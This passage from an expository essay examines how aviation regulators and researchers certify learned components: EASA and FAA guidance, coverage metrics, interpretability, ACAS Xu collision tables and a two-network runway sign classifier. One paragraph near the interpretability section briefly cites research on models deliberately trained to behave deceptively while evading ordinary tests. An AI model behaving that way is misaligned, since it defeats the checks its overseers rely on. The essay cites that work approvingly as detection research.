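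EASA treats the data as an essential part of the evidence about a learned system, but the applicant still has to state the system's intended function separately. In a September paper for Asia-Pacific regulators, EASA (2026) wrote that a learned system's behaviour "may be difficult to describe fully through flow-down of requirements" and "cannot be separated from the data and learning process used to develop it". Both statements could be quoted to support the view that the data and the loss are the specification, but the second comes from an explanation of the evidence regulators need that a system performs its intended function. The paper also advises regulators to ask applicants about the intended function, operational limits and data sources before discussing how to approve the system.

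### Limits on criticality

The guidance currently excludes learned components from the most critical functions. Airborne systems have assurance levels from A (strictest) to E. Air traffic systems use software assurance levels (SWAL) or assurance levels (AL), where 1 is the strictest.

| Document and kind of learning | Strictest airborne level allowed | Strictest air traffic levels allowed | Reason given |
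|---|---|---|---|
| EASA's Issue 2, supervised learning | C | SWAL 3 / AL 4 | Limited operating experience, and no settled methods yet for some objectives at the highest levels |
| EASA's Issue 2, unsupervised learning | D | SWAL 4 / AL 5 | Less mature methods, for example for generalisation bounds |
| Draft ED-324/ARP6983, supervised learning | C | SWAL 2 / AL 3 | Protection against the uncertainties of a new technology |

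EASA's guidance and the draft standard ED-324 both exclude systems that keep learning in service. Both allow supervised learning up to level C in aircraft, but ED-324 allows it one level higher than EASA does in air traffic systems. EASA therefore might not accept every system within the standard's scope, even if it recognises ED-324 as a means of compliance.

EASA's stated reasons for these limits don't include a network's lack of low-level requirements. Under DO-178C, ordinary software has to meet objectives about low-level requirements from level C upward, yet EASA is willing to consider a level C network on different evidence, including evidence about its data and training. EASA says it will "initially" accept only applications within the limits, which suggests that it might raise them if experience and methods improve.

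Issue 2 also rules out any reduction in the assurance level of items within a learned component. Proposed Issue 3 may be more flexible. According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm*, EASA would allow a one-level reduction for a system that demonstrably makes flying safer overall. An EASA board would judge each case, but no reduction would be allowed for the most catastrophic failures or below a set minimum level. The September 2026 paper sets no limit by level and instead calls for assurance in proportion to the safety risk and to how much people rely on the system.

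### The American approach

The FAA's approach is more general. In its 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, it favoured introducing AI gradually, starting with lower-risk uses, and planned to use industry standards. It also distinguished learned AI, which stays fixed in service, from learning AI, which continues to change. The draft of ED-324/ARP6983 that its committee presented at an FAA technical meeting in August 2025 covers only fixed models.

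The FAA also sponsored a 2026 report by Paul and colleagues on a runway alignment system at level A, two levels stricter than either EASA's Issue 2 or the draft standard would allow. The report doesn't commit the FAA to approving such a system.

Under the FAA-sponsored Overarching Properties, an applicant would have to state what the system is for, and could not substitute the loss or the dataset for that statement. To establish Intent, the applicant needs a correct and complete record of the wanted behaviour. Labelled pictures could form part of that record where words cannot adequately describe the behaviour, but the applicant would have to justify them by what the aircraft's users need. A low loss on those pictures would be evidence for Correctness, meaning that the network matches the record.

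## What is lost when nobody designed the internal parts?

A learned component can have written requirements, as EASA expects, but no design specification, because nobody has stated what any of its weights is for. Developers of ordinary software use statements of each part's purpose to find code that shouldn't be there and to draw conclusions about inputs they haven't tested.

### Finding a line that nobody asked for

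Suppose a programmer has copied the old muting rule for raised flaps into the gear warning:

```c
int gear_warning(int height, int airspeed, int locked)
{
    if (flaps_up) return 0;             /* no label */
    if (height < 500 && airspeed < 150 && locked == 0)
        return 1;                       /* LLR-31 */
    return 0;                           /* LLR-31 */
}
```

The testers work from LLR-31, which doesn't mention flaps. They start at 499 feet and 149 knots with the gear unlocked, and expect a warning. Then they change one value at a time, to 500 feet, 150 knots or locked gear, and expect no warning. The flaps are down on the test bench throughout, so all four tests pass. But when the testers measure structural coverage, they find that the first `return 0` never ran. They may have forgotten a test, the requirements may be incomplete, or the code may not belong in the program.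 No requirement mentions the flaps, so the engineers delete the line. If the flaps had been up on the bench, the first test would have failed and led them to the same line.

DO-178C requires tests to run every statement at assurance level C and, at the stricter level B, to make every decision come out both true and false. At level A, the strictest, tests must also show that each condition can change a decision by itself, a criterion that Hayhurst and colleagues explain in their NASA guide. If the programmer puts the muting inside the main decision, as `if (!flaps_up && height < 500 && ...)`, the four tests run every statement and take the decision both ways, so only the level A criterion exposes the extra condition.

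Aravantinos and Diehl regard a trace as a practical substitute for a full argument that a piece of code is justified. Writing one at least makes an engineer think about the justification. The design also helps with inputs nobody has tried. No tester has run the program at 137 feet, but anyone who reads `height < 500` can see that 137 takes the same path as 499, as LLR-31 requires.

### Why the method fails for a network

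The code that runs a trained network is mostly a loop that repeats the same arithmetic for each layer, and processing a single picture runs all of it. The same code could run a network that recognizes runways or one that reads road signs, because the two networks differ in their weights, which are stored numbers. An engineer can trace the loop to a requirement to multiply and add correctly, but that requirement has nothing to do with runways.

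*DeepXplore* (2017), a paper on testing networks, showed how little code coverage reveals. Ten randomly chosen inputs were enough to run every line of code for each of fifteen networks, including networks for driving and for recognising objects in photographs. Those ten inputs would have completed the structural testing required at level C.

Aravantinos and Diehl think it is generally impossible to write requirements for the weights instead. Their reason is much the same as in the pedestrian dilemma, since engineers who could break the function into smaller requirements could program it by hand. Aravantinos and Diehl replace low-level requirements and a software architecture with the training dataset, the network's architecture and the learning configuration, because a training program can produce the network from these alone.

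This is good support for the view that the recipe is a specification, since DO-178C defines low-level requirements as sufficient for writing code. But Aravantinos and Diehl also remove low-level tests from their scheme, because no low-level requirements remain to test against. LLR-31 gives a programmer enough information to write `gear_warning` and a tester the right result at 499 feet, and the recipe can replace it only for the programmer.

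A training program could automatically trace each weight to the examples that influenced it most. Aravantinos and Diehl consider this feasible but useless in practice. A reviewer who learned that 40 pictures of wet tarmac had shaped a certain weight still wouldn't know what the weight did, and so couldn't judge whether it was justified.

They propose tracing the engineers' decisions instead. For the data, they add a document that divides the domain into parts, such as one-way streets and roundabouts, and trace each picture to a part. If too many pictures belong to one part, the division is too coarse. For the network, they trace each version to the previous version and to a measured improvement. The runway team might record that adding a thirteenth layer raised the share of estimates within half a metre from 98.1% to 98.6%. This record justifies having the layer but doesn't explain what the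 layer does with tyre marks.

Aravantinos and Diehl admit that a developer could cheat by delivering the last version and calling it the first. Making everyone start from an approved simple network and add one layer at a time would be one remedy, but some networks work well only after several additions. Aravantinos and Diehl also published the reviews from a conference that rejected their paper. One reviewer objected that the document dividing up the domain gives no confidence that a trained network will meet its high-level requirements.

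### Counting neurons instead of lines

*DeepXplore* introduced neuron coverage as a replacement for code coverage. A test covers a neuron if the neuron's output exceeds a chosen threshold. For a set of tests T, a threshold t and a set of neurons N, the measure is

$$NC(T,t)=\frac{|\{n\in N : f_n(x)>t \text{ for some } x\in T\}|}{|N|}$$

where f_n(x) is the output of neuron n on input x. The ten inputs that ran every line of code covered between 0.3% and 33.1% of the neurons, depending on the network. The measure also responds to what the inputs contain. In a network that reads handwritten digits, two pictures of the same digit shared about 74 of some 84 active neurons on average, while pictures of different digits shared about 46.

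Covering a neuron doesn't explain it, however. A gear warning made of a single neuron is enough to show this. Write 1 for yes and 0 for no, and let the neuron warn when

$$\text{low}+\text{slow}+\text{unlocked}-\text{flaps up}>2.5$$

Any test that produces a warning gives 100% neuron coverage. The neuron is also right in all 12 cases for which the developers have recordings. But it contains the muting rule, so when a low, slow aircraft with its gear unlocked raises its flaps, the sum falls from 3 to 2 and the warning stops. HLR-12 would require a weight of 0 for the flaps, but this neuron has −1.

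Stricter measures might find the fault. *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* (Usman, Sun and colleagues, 2022) evaluates six measures, including an adaptation of the level A criterion, on networks including TaxiNet, which guides a taxiing aircraft. For the single neuron, the level A criterion would require a test in which raising the flaps alone changes the output, and that test would reveal the muting. In a large network, though, the conditions are the outputs of other neurons, and a tester can find an input that flips one of them without learning whether it should have flipped.

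Studies have mostly found little evidence that higher coverage goes with better networks or better tests. *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) reports its main result in its title. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks*, repeated an earlier sceptical study with nine models and four datasets. They retrained models on tests that had raised coverage and on tests that hadn't, and found no significant difference in the quality of the resulting models. Methods that used the network's gradients to look for errors found more defects than methods that tried to raise coverage. But retraining on the failures from one kind of method didn't repair the failures from the other, so the two kinds found different failures. The survey *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models*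 (2025) concludes that current measures often correlate weakly with finding errors, and that researchers haven't agreed on how to evaluate them.

A weak correlation with errors doesn't by itself rule out neuron coverage as a measure. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, point out that in ordinary software, too, a few tests of odd cases may find many faults while covering little code. They consider the lack of natural units a deeper problem. A test either runs a line of code or doesn't, but a neuron's output varies continuously, so somebody has to choose a threshold for counting the neuron as covered.

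Kim and colleagues examined a leading measure that avoids thresholds by using the spread of each neuron's outputs. If two tests give outputs of 10 and −10, the variance is 100. Two further tests with outputs of 5 and −5 reduce it to 62.5, so more testing lowers the coverage. The measure's inventors therefore ignored tests that don't raise the score, but then the result depends on the order of the tests. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, the order alone lowered coverage by up to 10.42%. The measure also has no maximum, so testers can't tell when they have finished.

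Even a measure without these faults couldn't show whether a network should have a particular neuron. Engineers can consult the requirements to decide whether to keep a line of code that hasn't run. If a neuron hasn't become active, they can look for a picture that activates it, but no requirement covers the neuron itself.

### What happens to "unintended function"

Engineers often detect an unintended function by finding code that doesn't trace to a requirement. No weight in a network traces to a requirement, so this test can't distinguish the dangerous weights from the rest. Critics can conclude that a learned system has no design specification. The Overarching Properties have the same problem, because nobody can show that the unrequired parts of a network are harmless without knowing which parts are required.

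This conclusion is correct about the test, but the concept still applies. The single-neuron warning violates HLR-12 whether or not anyone can read its weights, and a trial with the flaps up would prove it. Engineers have lost a way to discover the violation without thinking of that trial.

NASA researchers hoped to recover some of this ability. *Are we ready for the first EASA guidance*, Brat's slides on an early draft of that guidance, lists the lack of any guarantee against unintended function among the regulator's challenges and describes NASA's work on coverage for networks as early. One of NASA's tools, Prophecy, extracts rules of the form σ ⇒ P from a network and then tries to prove them. For example, σ might be a pattern of active and inactive neurons, and P might be that the runway network places the aircraft left of the centre line.

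A proof would cover every picture that produces the pattern, including pictures nobody has taken. In this respect it resembles the inference from `height < 500` to 137 feet. Engineers can't get this coverage from ordinary testing, however much they do. But the proof would establish only what the network will answer, not whether the aircraft really is left of the line in all those pictures.

### Compilers and medicines

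Defenders can reply that engineers and doctors already trust things whose internal workings nobody designed or understands. Compilers are one precedent, since no person chooses which part of the processor will hold the airspeed while `gear_warning` runs, and few people ever check.

Engineers can trust the compiled program because they have the source code. The rules of the programming language define what `height < 500` means at every height, so a machine instruction that departs from that meaning is wrong even if nobody has considered the case. In aviation, testers still run the compiled program to check it, and at level A developers must do extra verification if the compiler produces machine code that they can't trace directly to the source. Aravantinos and Diehl likewise hold that nobody should trust a code generator without an argument for doing so, though people can at least inspect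 ordinary generated code.

The compiler precedent therefore applies to converting a trained model into the version that runs on the aircraft, because the trained model gives an answer for every picture, and the converted version can be checked against those answers. It doesn't apply to training, because the labels settle the right answer only for pictures in the dataset, so there is no complete source text to check the network against.

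Medicines are a closer analogy for training. Doctors have prescribed lithium for bipolar disorder for decades, though researchers still don't fully know how it works. Regulators can approve such a drug based on trials in which investigators state in advance what outcome they will measure. If treated patients do sufficiently better than the others, the result counts even if nobody knows the mechanism. This is good evidence, and engineers who test a network against written requirements rely on the same kind.

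Testing is harder to rely on when failures must be very rare. If none of 3,000 patients has a certain reaction, the 95% upper limit on its rate is about 1 in 1,000. That uncertainty can be acceptable in medicine, because a treatment may be worth some risk to someone who is ill, and because doctors can watch for harm and stop the treatment. Patients on lithium, for example, have regular blood tests because the effective dose is close to the toxic one. Regulators can also withdraw a drug when rarer harms emerge. Engineers have much less room to learn from failures when an aircraft function is allowed to fail only once in a billion hours.

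Knowing the mechanism helps most with harms too rare for a trial to detect. A pharmacologist who knows how two drugs act may predict that they will be dangerous together before any patient has taken both. Behavioural evidence may well be enough for Pai's backup sign detector, whose failure is minor, or at level D, where DO-178C has no objectives about low-level requirements. For more critical functions, engineers need some other reason to trust the network on untested inputs.

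### Looking for the reasons inside the network

EASA hopes that explanations of a network's behaviour can supply part of that reason. Its Issue 2 sets objectives for what it calls development and post-operations explainability, which is meant for engineers, certification authorities and accident investigators. The applicant identifies who needs explanations (EXP-01), characterises what each group needs (EXP-02), and chooses and documents methods that meet those needs (EXP-03). Under EXP-02, the explanations should at least help to strengthen the link between inputs and outputs, detect remaining bias and support the "absence of unintended behaviours".

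The methods may explain the network as a whole or a single output. For image networks, EASA mentions pictures that activate a neuron most strongly, and saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that mattered most to an answer. If a saliency map for a correct runway estimate highlighted the wing's shadow, the engineers would have reason to investigate.

These objectives require much less than a reason for every weight. EASA acknowledges that its W-shaped process may not make a network's inner design transparent enough, and it presents the methods only as illustrations while research continues. It also considers explanations impractical unless learning assurance has already established confidence in the system's performance, so an applicant can't offer an explanation in place of the tests.

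More ambitious research, known as mechanistic interpretability, tries to work out the computation inside a network. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe the problem much as the critics do: "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn."

In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic studied language models. Single neurons often respond to several unrelated concepts, so the team trained a replacement for part of the model, built from "features" that people can interpret more easily. They then traced how the features affected one another on a particular prompt. In one case, a model was given the letter N and had to finish the acronym of an invented "National Digital Analytics Group". The team found that three main paths, from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group", promoted the letters D, A and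 G. An engineer would like to have this sort of account of a runway estimate.

Such an account explains only part of a model's behaviour. For a model with 18 layers, the largest replacement model predicted the same next word as the original on 50% of a varied set of prompts, from which the team had removed the easiest cases. They can add corrections that make the outputs match exactly for a single prompt, but the two models may still work differently. When the team altered features to test their diagrams, the effects were mostly consistent with them. The method also doesn't explain attention, the mechanism that determines which earlier words a language model uses. Simplifying a diagram typically removes nine tenths of its nodes and loses 20% of the explained behaviour, but often still leaves hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections.

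Researchers call the part of a network that produces a particular behaviour a circuit, and they have ways to test whether they have found the right one. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) uses two scores. Let m be a measure of how well the model does a task. Faithfulness compares the circuit C working alone with the full model M:

$$\text{Faithfulness}(C)=\frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(M)-m(\varnothing)}$$

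Each m is an average over many inputs, and ∅ means that the researchers have replaced the activity of every node with its average value. Completeness is the same fraction, calculated for the model without the circuit. Suppose the full model scores 10, the model with every node replaced scores 2, the circuit alone scores 9, and the model without the circuit scores 4. Faithfulness is then 7/8, or about 0.88, and completeness is 2/8, or 0.25. A perfect circuit would score 1 for faithfulness and 0 for completeness. The completeness of 0.25 means that something outside the circuit can still do part of the task, which is what an engineer looking for unintended functions most needs to know.

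*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) collects earlier findings that many published circuits fail strict versions of these tests. Faithfulness scores can change a lot with small differences in how researchers switch off the rest of the network, and a circuit with a good average score can still fail on individual inputs. In *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs*, Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues (2026) report the more encouraging result that a small part of a language model can reproduce the full model's most probable next words. But the line that mutes the gear warning is also a small part of a program, and it has no effect on ordinary landings. An explanation of the main behaviour could easily leave out a part like that.

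Barez and colleagues say that many behaviours remain unexplained and several mechanisms may fit the same behaviour. They also warn that failing to find a dangerous mechanism in a replacement model doesn't show that the original lacks it. Most of the methods come from work on language models, and there are still few large studies of modern image networks, the kind a runway camera would need.

Some better evidence comes from models that researchers deliberately trained to behave deceptively in ways that ordinary tests miss. Barez and colleagues cite work that detected this behaviour from the models' internal activity, which comes close to what structural coverage does for a program. However, the researchers had planted the behaviour, so they knew there was something to find.

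### Can a mechanism found afterwards be a standard?

Suppose interpretability improves until engineers have an accurate account of every part of the runway network. At first the account would be only a description in Turner's sense, meaning the engineers would correct it whenever it failed to predict what the network did.

A description of the network's mechanism could become a specification even if it was written after training. DO-178C lets a team write requirements after the code, and EASA allows reverse engineering to fill gaps in a component's records when it moves to a stricter assurance level. The engineers would have to decide that they wanted the mechanism, and then hold later versions of the network to it. For example, they might find that the network uses the painted centre line to judge distance by day and the edge lights by night. Safety assessors might approve the centre line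 but object to the edge lights, because some of them could be out. The team could then write a derived requirement that the estimate must not depend on any single light, and reject a later network that broke it, even one with a better test score.

The decision needs a standard from outside the network. An engineer can fully understand the single-neuron gear warning and correctly report that it switches off when the flaps are raised. If the team adopted every mechanism it found as a requirement, that description would become a requirement and the network would satisfy it. Barez and colleagues similarly argue that understanding the circuits behind a language model's refusals doesn't establish what the model should value. The weight of −1 is a mistake because HLR-12 makes no exception for flaps. An engineer who has both the explanation and HLR-12 can change the weight to 0.

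## How does the question come out for two aircraft functions?

How fully data can specify a network's behaviour depends largely on whether anyone can list the possible inputs. To prevent collisions between two aircraft, engineers can lay out a grid of possible encounters and compute an answer for each. Nobody can list every picture a camera might take of an airport sign, so the developers of a sign reader must rely on written requirements, sample pictures and a second network.

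### A table of answers

ACAS X is a family of systems that detect a likely collision and advise a manoeuvre. ACAS Xa advises the pilots of large aircraft to climb or descend, and ACAS Xu, the version for uncrewed aircraft, can also advise turns. For turns, ACAS Xu describes an encounter with seven numbers: the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), its bearing, its relative heading, both speeds, the time until the aircraft lose their vertical separation, and the previous advisory. It then chooses one of five advisories: clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left or strong right.

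The designers compute a score Q(s, a) for each advisory a in each state s. Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, give the rule, which a computer applies again and again until the scores settle:

$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow R(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}T(s'\mid s,a)\,\max_{a'}Q(s',a')$$

The reward R penalises near-collisions, unnecessary alerts and changes of direction. T is the probability that state s′ comes next, and γ discounts later rewards. In flight, the system looks up the current state and issues the advisory with the highest score.

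Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018), in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, describe a version of the ACAS Xu table with 120 million grid points and five scores at each. It takes more than 2 GB, even after the designers thinned it by a factor of 180, and they wanted something under 120 MB for older avionics. Julian and his colleagues trained a 2.4 MB network to reproduce the scores.

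This training data has few of the faults of labelled photographs. A computer derived the answer for every grid point from one formula, so no labeller had to make judgments such as what counts as a pedestrian in a photograph. Engineers can run the network on every grid point and compare its outputs with those answers.

Julian and colleagues also used the table as a standard for choosing the loss. Suppose the table's scores are 5.0 for left and 4.9 for right, and the network returns 4.9 and 5.0. The squared errors are tiny, but the aircraft turns right instead of left. They therefore penalized the network more heavily for underrating the best advisory or overrating the others. With this loss, the network reproduced 90–94% of the table's turning advisories, compared with 72–74% for ordinary squared error.

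### Checking every grid point

In August 2026, Christensen and colleagues published a study of "safety nets", which combine a network with a list of its known errors. They used HCAS, which advises turns, and VCAS, which advises climbs and descents. Julian and Kochenderfer based these simplified open-source systems on early versions of ACAS Xu and ACAS Xa. The error counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

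| | HCAS | VCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 40 | 9 |
| Grid points per network | 53,792 | 4,053,465 |
| Grid points in total | 2.15 million | 36.5 million |
| Share the networks get right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Wrong grid points | About 7,500 | About 810,000 |
| Training time on one workstation | 77 hours | 269 hours |
| Size of the networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Size of the corrections | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |

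After training, a program runs each network on every point of its grid and stores the table's advisory wherever the network's differs. In operation, the system rounds each measurement to a grid value. For example, HCAS treats an intruder 1,180 feet away as 1,000 feet away, because the neighbouring grid values are 1,000 and 1,500. The system then returns the stored advisory for the rounded state if there is one and otherwise runs the network. The combined system therefore agrees with the table at every grid point.

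Christensen and colleagues trained and tested on the same data, which would normally be a serious mistake. Here it is reasonable, because the system never has to produce an output for a state outside the grid. They also tried many architectures and two kinds of training target. Even the worst network would have been right at every grid point once corrected, so in this system the loss and the architecture affect only the number of errors, and therefore the size of the corrections needed to meet the specification.

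Without the corrections, it would matter where the errors fall. Boniol, Brunel and colleagues (2026), in *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams*, compared five public ACAS Xu networks with the ACAS Xu tables. The networks agreed with the tables on 92–99% of the states clear of conflict, but on only 57–70% of those that required a turn. Some of this disagreement may come from differences between versions of the table.

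The safety nets reduce memory about eightfold for HCAS and fivefold for VCAS, relative to the table sizes that Julian and Kochenderfer give for those systems (40.6 MB and 1.22 GB). Christensen and colleagues report larger reductions, almost three orders of magnitude for HCAS and slightly more than one for VCAS, because they compare both with a 4 GiB table for ACAS X. The HCAS and VCAS tables also hold a score for every advisory, whereas the safety nets give only the best one. A list of the best advisories, at one byte per grid point, would take about 2 MiB for HCAS and 35 MiB for VCAS. Both lists are smaller than the corresponding safety nets, although Christensen and colleagues estimate that more compact storage could shrink the VCAS safety net to about 20 MiB.

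### Earlier proofs about the networks

Researchers had been trying to prove properties of ACAS Xu networks for almost a decade. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) built a solver that searches for an input on which a network violates a stated property. If the solver shows that no such input exists, the property holds throughout a continuous region, including between grid points. They checked ten properties on an array of 45 networks, though they checked several of the properties on only one network.

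The researchers responded differently to two of the failures. The first property required that "clear of conflict" never be the worst-scoring advisory when the intruder is distant and much slower. It failed on 35 of the 36 networks tested, but the researchers later accepted this behaviour because the networks strongly favour repeating the previous advisory. The second property required that after a "weak left", with a large vertical separation, the network either repeat "weak left" or announce that the conflict is over. The solver found an input on which the network disagreed with the table, and the researchers planned to retrain the network. By Turner's test, the property about distant intruders was only a description of what the researchers expected, while the table was a specification.

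A solver of this kind returns one violation, which may be an isolated case or one of many. *The #DNN-Verification Problem* (2023) estimates the number of violations and finds that one of the networks violates the property about distant intruders on at least 2.35% of the inputs the property covers.

None of these properties establishes that two aircraft will stay apart, because that depends on how they move after each advisory. *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (2021) points out that such solvers don't support continuous motion. To get around this, Julian and Kochenderfer divided the possible encounters into small cells, found every advisory the network could give in each cell, and calculated which cells the aircraft could reach a second later. They proved that their HCAS networks would prevent near-collisions if both aircraft kept within tight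 limits on how they turned. VCAS passed a similar test, but near-collisions became possible when the pilot could react three seconds late, because the network kept reversing its advice. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (2022) worked backwards from unsafe states to reach the conclusion in its title.

### Between the grid points

The guarantee for a safety net covers the grid points, and rounding determines the advice everywhere else. Once engineers have written down the rounding rule, every state within the permitted ranges has exactly one right answer, which no set of photographs can provide. But the rule is an addition to the data, and it can be crude. HCAS has bearings 9 degrees apart, so at a distance of 5,000 feet neighbouring grid points are almost 800 feet apart, while a horizontal separation of less than 500 feet can count as a near-collision.

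Simulations by Julian and colleagues suggest that a network can sometimes do better than rounding. Their large network disagreed with the table at 2.02% of grid points, yet in 1.5 million simulated encounters it had a near-collision rate of 1.27 per 10,000, compared with 1.55 for the table. In one encounter, a network alerted seven seconds earlier than the table and so avoided a near-collision. Julian and colleagues think this is because a network's output changes smoothly between grid points. The advantage may be slight, since a later comparison with smaller networks and a revised table gave rates of 1.45 and 1.47. Under a rule that the network must always match the table, every departure would be an error, including any that prevented a collision.

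Safety nets can also cover the space between grid points directly. Christensen and colleagues describe a 2021 version whose developers used formal verification to check whole boxes of states. The check covered 304,000 boxes, but only for one pair of speeds and for aircraft that had already lost vertical separation.

### Is the table right?

The designers of ACAS Xu have changed the table when they disliked its results. Julian and colleagues report that it produced too many split advisories, in which the system announces that the conflict is over and then has to alert again. The designers updated the scores to fix this. Julian and Kochenderfer also changed the table for HCAS. They wanted the system to stay safe under looser limits on turning, so they lowered the penalty for alerting, recomputed the table and trained new networks on it. The table is a specification for the network, but it also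 has to meet requirements of its own.

Boniol and colleagues give more reason to check ACAS Xu's tables. They converted the five tables, one for each previous advisory, into an exact form that a computer can search completely, and tested them against the ten properties from *Reluplex*. Four of the properties failed in at least one table, and each counterexample was a real entry in the original. For example, the system should not advise a strong turn when the aircraft are far apart vertically, but it sometimes does when the previous advisory was a weak turn.

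The tables may still be safe despite these failures, because Katz and colleagues had checked some of the properties for only one previous advisory, and those properties may not suit the others. Boniol and colleagues ask whether the ground truth should be the tables or the operational expectations behind the properties. Turner's test gives no general answer, because engineers have to decide in each case whether to correct the table or drop the property.

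Matching the table at every grid point is therefore weak evidence of safety. Julian and Kochenderfer's proof for HCAS assumed that the intruder flew at 185 feet per second and the other aircraft at 200. When they made the speeds equal, they could no longer prove that the aircraft would stay apart. Christensen and colleagues set both speeds to 200. The failed proof doesn't show that their system is dangerous, because the method overestimates how close the intruder can get.

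Keeping only the best advisory for each state also discards the scores, which ACAS Xu uses when there are several intruders. One method is to add each advisory's scores across the intruders. Suppose left scores 10 and right scores 9 for one intruder, while left scores 2 and right scores 8 for another. The totals are 12 for left and 17 for right, so the aircraft should turn right. A system that kept only the best advisories would have "left" for one intruder and "right" for the other, with no way to choose between them.

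HCAS is also much simpler than the real system, where speeds range up to 600 knots. Christensen and colleagues estimate that a full grid would have about 1.2 billion states, compared with 53,792 for one HCAS network. At the 20 microseconds per state they measured for HCAS, a computer could check the full grid in about seven hours, so exhaustive checking might well remain practical.

### Reading runway signs

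The runway sign classifier finds signs in pictures from a camera on the aircraft and reports what kind they are. Its developers wanted to use existing standards as far as possible. They began with a general scheme for level D from *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel, 2022). Level D is the least strict level with any objectives to meet.

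In this scheme, engineers write the high-level requirements in words, and training takes place before software development begins. The software team receives the trained network as its low-level requirements, which makes sense because the network consists of simple arithmetic operations that a programmer can turn into code. The programmer may also need some written low-level requirements, for example for the matrix multiplication library. Dmitriev and colleagues considered treating the weights as a data file that configures the software instead, but they thought it would be impossible to verify all the behaviour that results from the file, as DO-178C would then require.

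They accept that nobody can trace a weight to a function. This doesn't complicate approval at level D, because the objectives about low-level requirements and structural coverage begin at level C. Developers still test the finished software against the written high-level requirements. The network is as opaque as it would be at a stricter level, but its failures matter less because a sign reader at level D only assists pilots, who keep watching for signs themselves.

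In *Runway Sign Classifier*, Dmitriev, Schumann and colleagues (2023) move up to level C, for a system that could warn the crew or brake automatically if the aircraft were about to pass a holding sign without permission. They now treat the datasets as high-level software requirements, since they reason that datasets directly define the system's behaviour. But they also write requirements for the datasets, which must include pictures from three airports, in four kinds of weather, at four times of day, and from three ranges each of distance, height and sideways offset.

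The DataTrace tool links the pictures to these requirements. Engineers tag each picture while preparing the data. A picture taken in Boston in fog at dawn, for example, might have the tags KBOS, FOG and DAWN. DataTrace fetches the written requirements from a database, connects each one to the pictures with its tag, and counts those pictures. A requirement without pictures would stand out, just as a requirement without code does in ordinary software.

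Readers can use the published counts to find gaps in the dataset. The counts list 228 pictures in fair weather, 108 in rain, 96 in fog and 48 in snow, for a total of 480. The counts for the four times of day add up to 552, so 72 pictures apparently have no weather tag. The conditions can combine in 1,296 ways, so 552 pictures can cover fewer than half of the combinations. The requirements don't cover combinations, so a dataset could meet all of them without a picture of Boston in snow at dusk.

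### Two networks and a monitor

Dmitriev and colleagues meet some of the level C objectives about low-level requirements by testing the network, and they address the rest by changing the system's design. They run two different networks in parallel, and a monitor blocks the output if the networks disagree. They argue that, under established aviation practice, each network then needs to meet only level D, though the system as a whole meets level C. EASA's Issue 2, published the following year, might not allow this, since it rules out lowering the assurance level of items within a learned component.

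The developers made the two networks as different as they could, and different people built them. One has a 19-layer core, runs in MATLAB and was trained on images from the flight simulator FlightGear. The other has a 50-layer core, runs in Python and was trained on images from another simulator, X-Plane.

The monitor checks that both networks report the same kind of sign in roughly the same place. Each network draws a box around the sign, and the monitor divides the area the boxes share by the total area they cover. If two boxes are each 100 pixels square and one is 50 pixels to the right of the other, they share 5,000 pixels and cover 15,000, which gives 0.33. The monitor would accept this because its threshold is 0.32. The developers chose that threshold so the system would give an output more than 95% of the time. They based it on how closely the networks agreed on test pictures, and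 had no requirement for how accurately a box must fit a sign.

Dmitriev and colleagues examined 23 additional objectives for level C. They met 14 directly and 4 by testing the network instead of the compiled code, and they justified the other 5 by the two-network design. Those 5 include tracing low-level requirements to high-level ones, identifying derived requirements and covering the code's structure with tests, which depend most on knowing what each part is for.

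A second network is a reasonable safeguard but can't fully replace that knowledge. The monitor detects disagreement, so it would miss any error both networks share. Training on different pictures reduces this risk, though both simulators could easily omit the same case, such as signs half buried in snow. In the audit of MMStar, when two models both missed the labelled answer, they usually chose the same alternative.

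The design also makes it hard to regard the datasets as the highest standard. The two networks learned from different datasets. If those datasets were the requirements, the networks would have different requirements, and a disagreement between them wouldn't show that either was wrong. The disagreement suggests an error only because both networks are supposed to do the same job, which the developers had described in words.

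### The four functions compared

| What a specification does | Collision avoidance | Runway signs |
|---|---|---|
| States intent independently | The table does this for the network, but designers revise it to meet safety goals | Written requirements do this, and labelled pictures add detail |
| Covers every input in scope | The table does, with a rounding rule | Written conditions set the scope, but don't give the answer for a new picture |
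| Lets someone judge an output | Anyone can look up the answer, at least for one intruder | Somebody has to look at the picture and read the sign |
| Gives each part a reason | Each correction has one, but the weights don't | Each tagged picture has one, but the weights don't |

Neither system comes with a reason for each weight, but this matters much less for HCAS and VCAS because a computer has checked every input on their grid, and any unintended advice is already among the corrections. The sign reader will process new, untested pictures on every flight.

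The collision table is good evidence that data can specify a learned component almost completely, but engineers hardly need learning in this case. Boniol and colleagues stored ACAS Xu's best advisories exactly, without a network, in a diagram of yes-or-no tests that shares repeated branches. This reduced each table from 944 MB, which included its scores, to between 1.8 and 2.8 MB. Under Salay and Czarnecki's rule, a team would have to ask whether an ordinary program like this could do the job before training a network, and for a single intruder it probably could.

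## What can be specified in addition to the data?

Engineers can write rules that exclude some wrong answers, even though nobody can list the right answer for every camera image. Salay and Czarnecki, who reject training sets as specifications, call such rules partial specifications. A partial specification may allow several outputs for a valid input, while a complete one allows exactly one.

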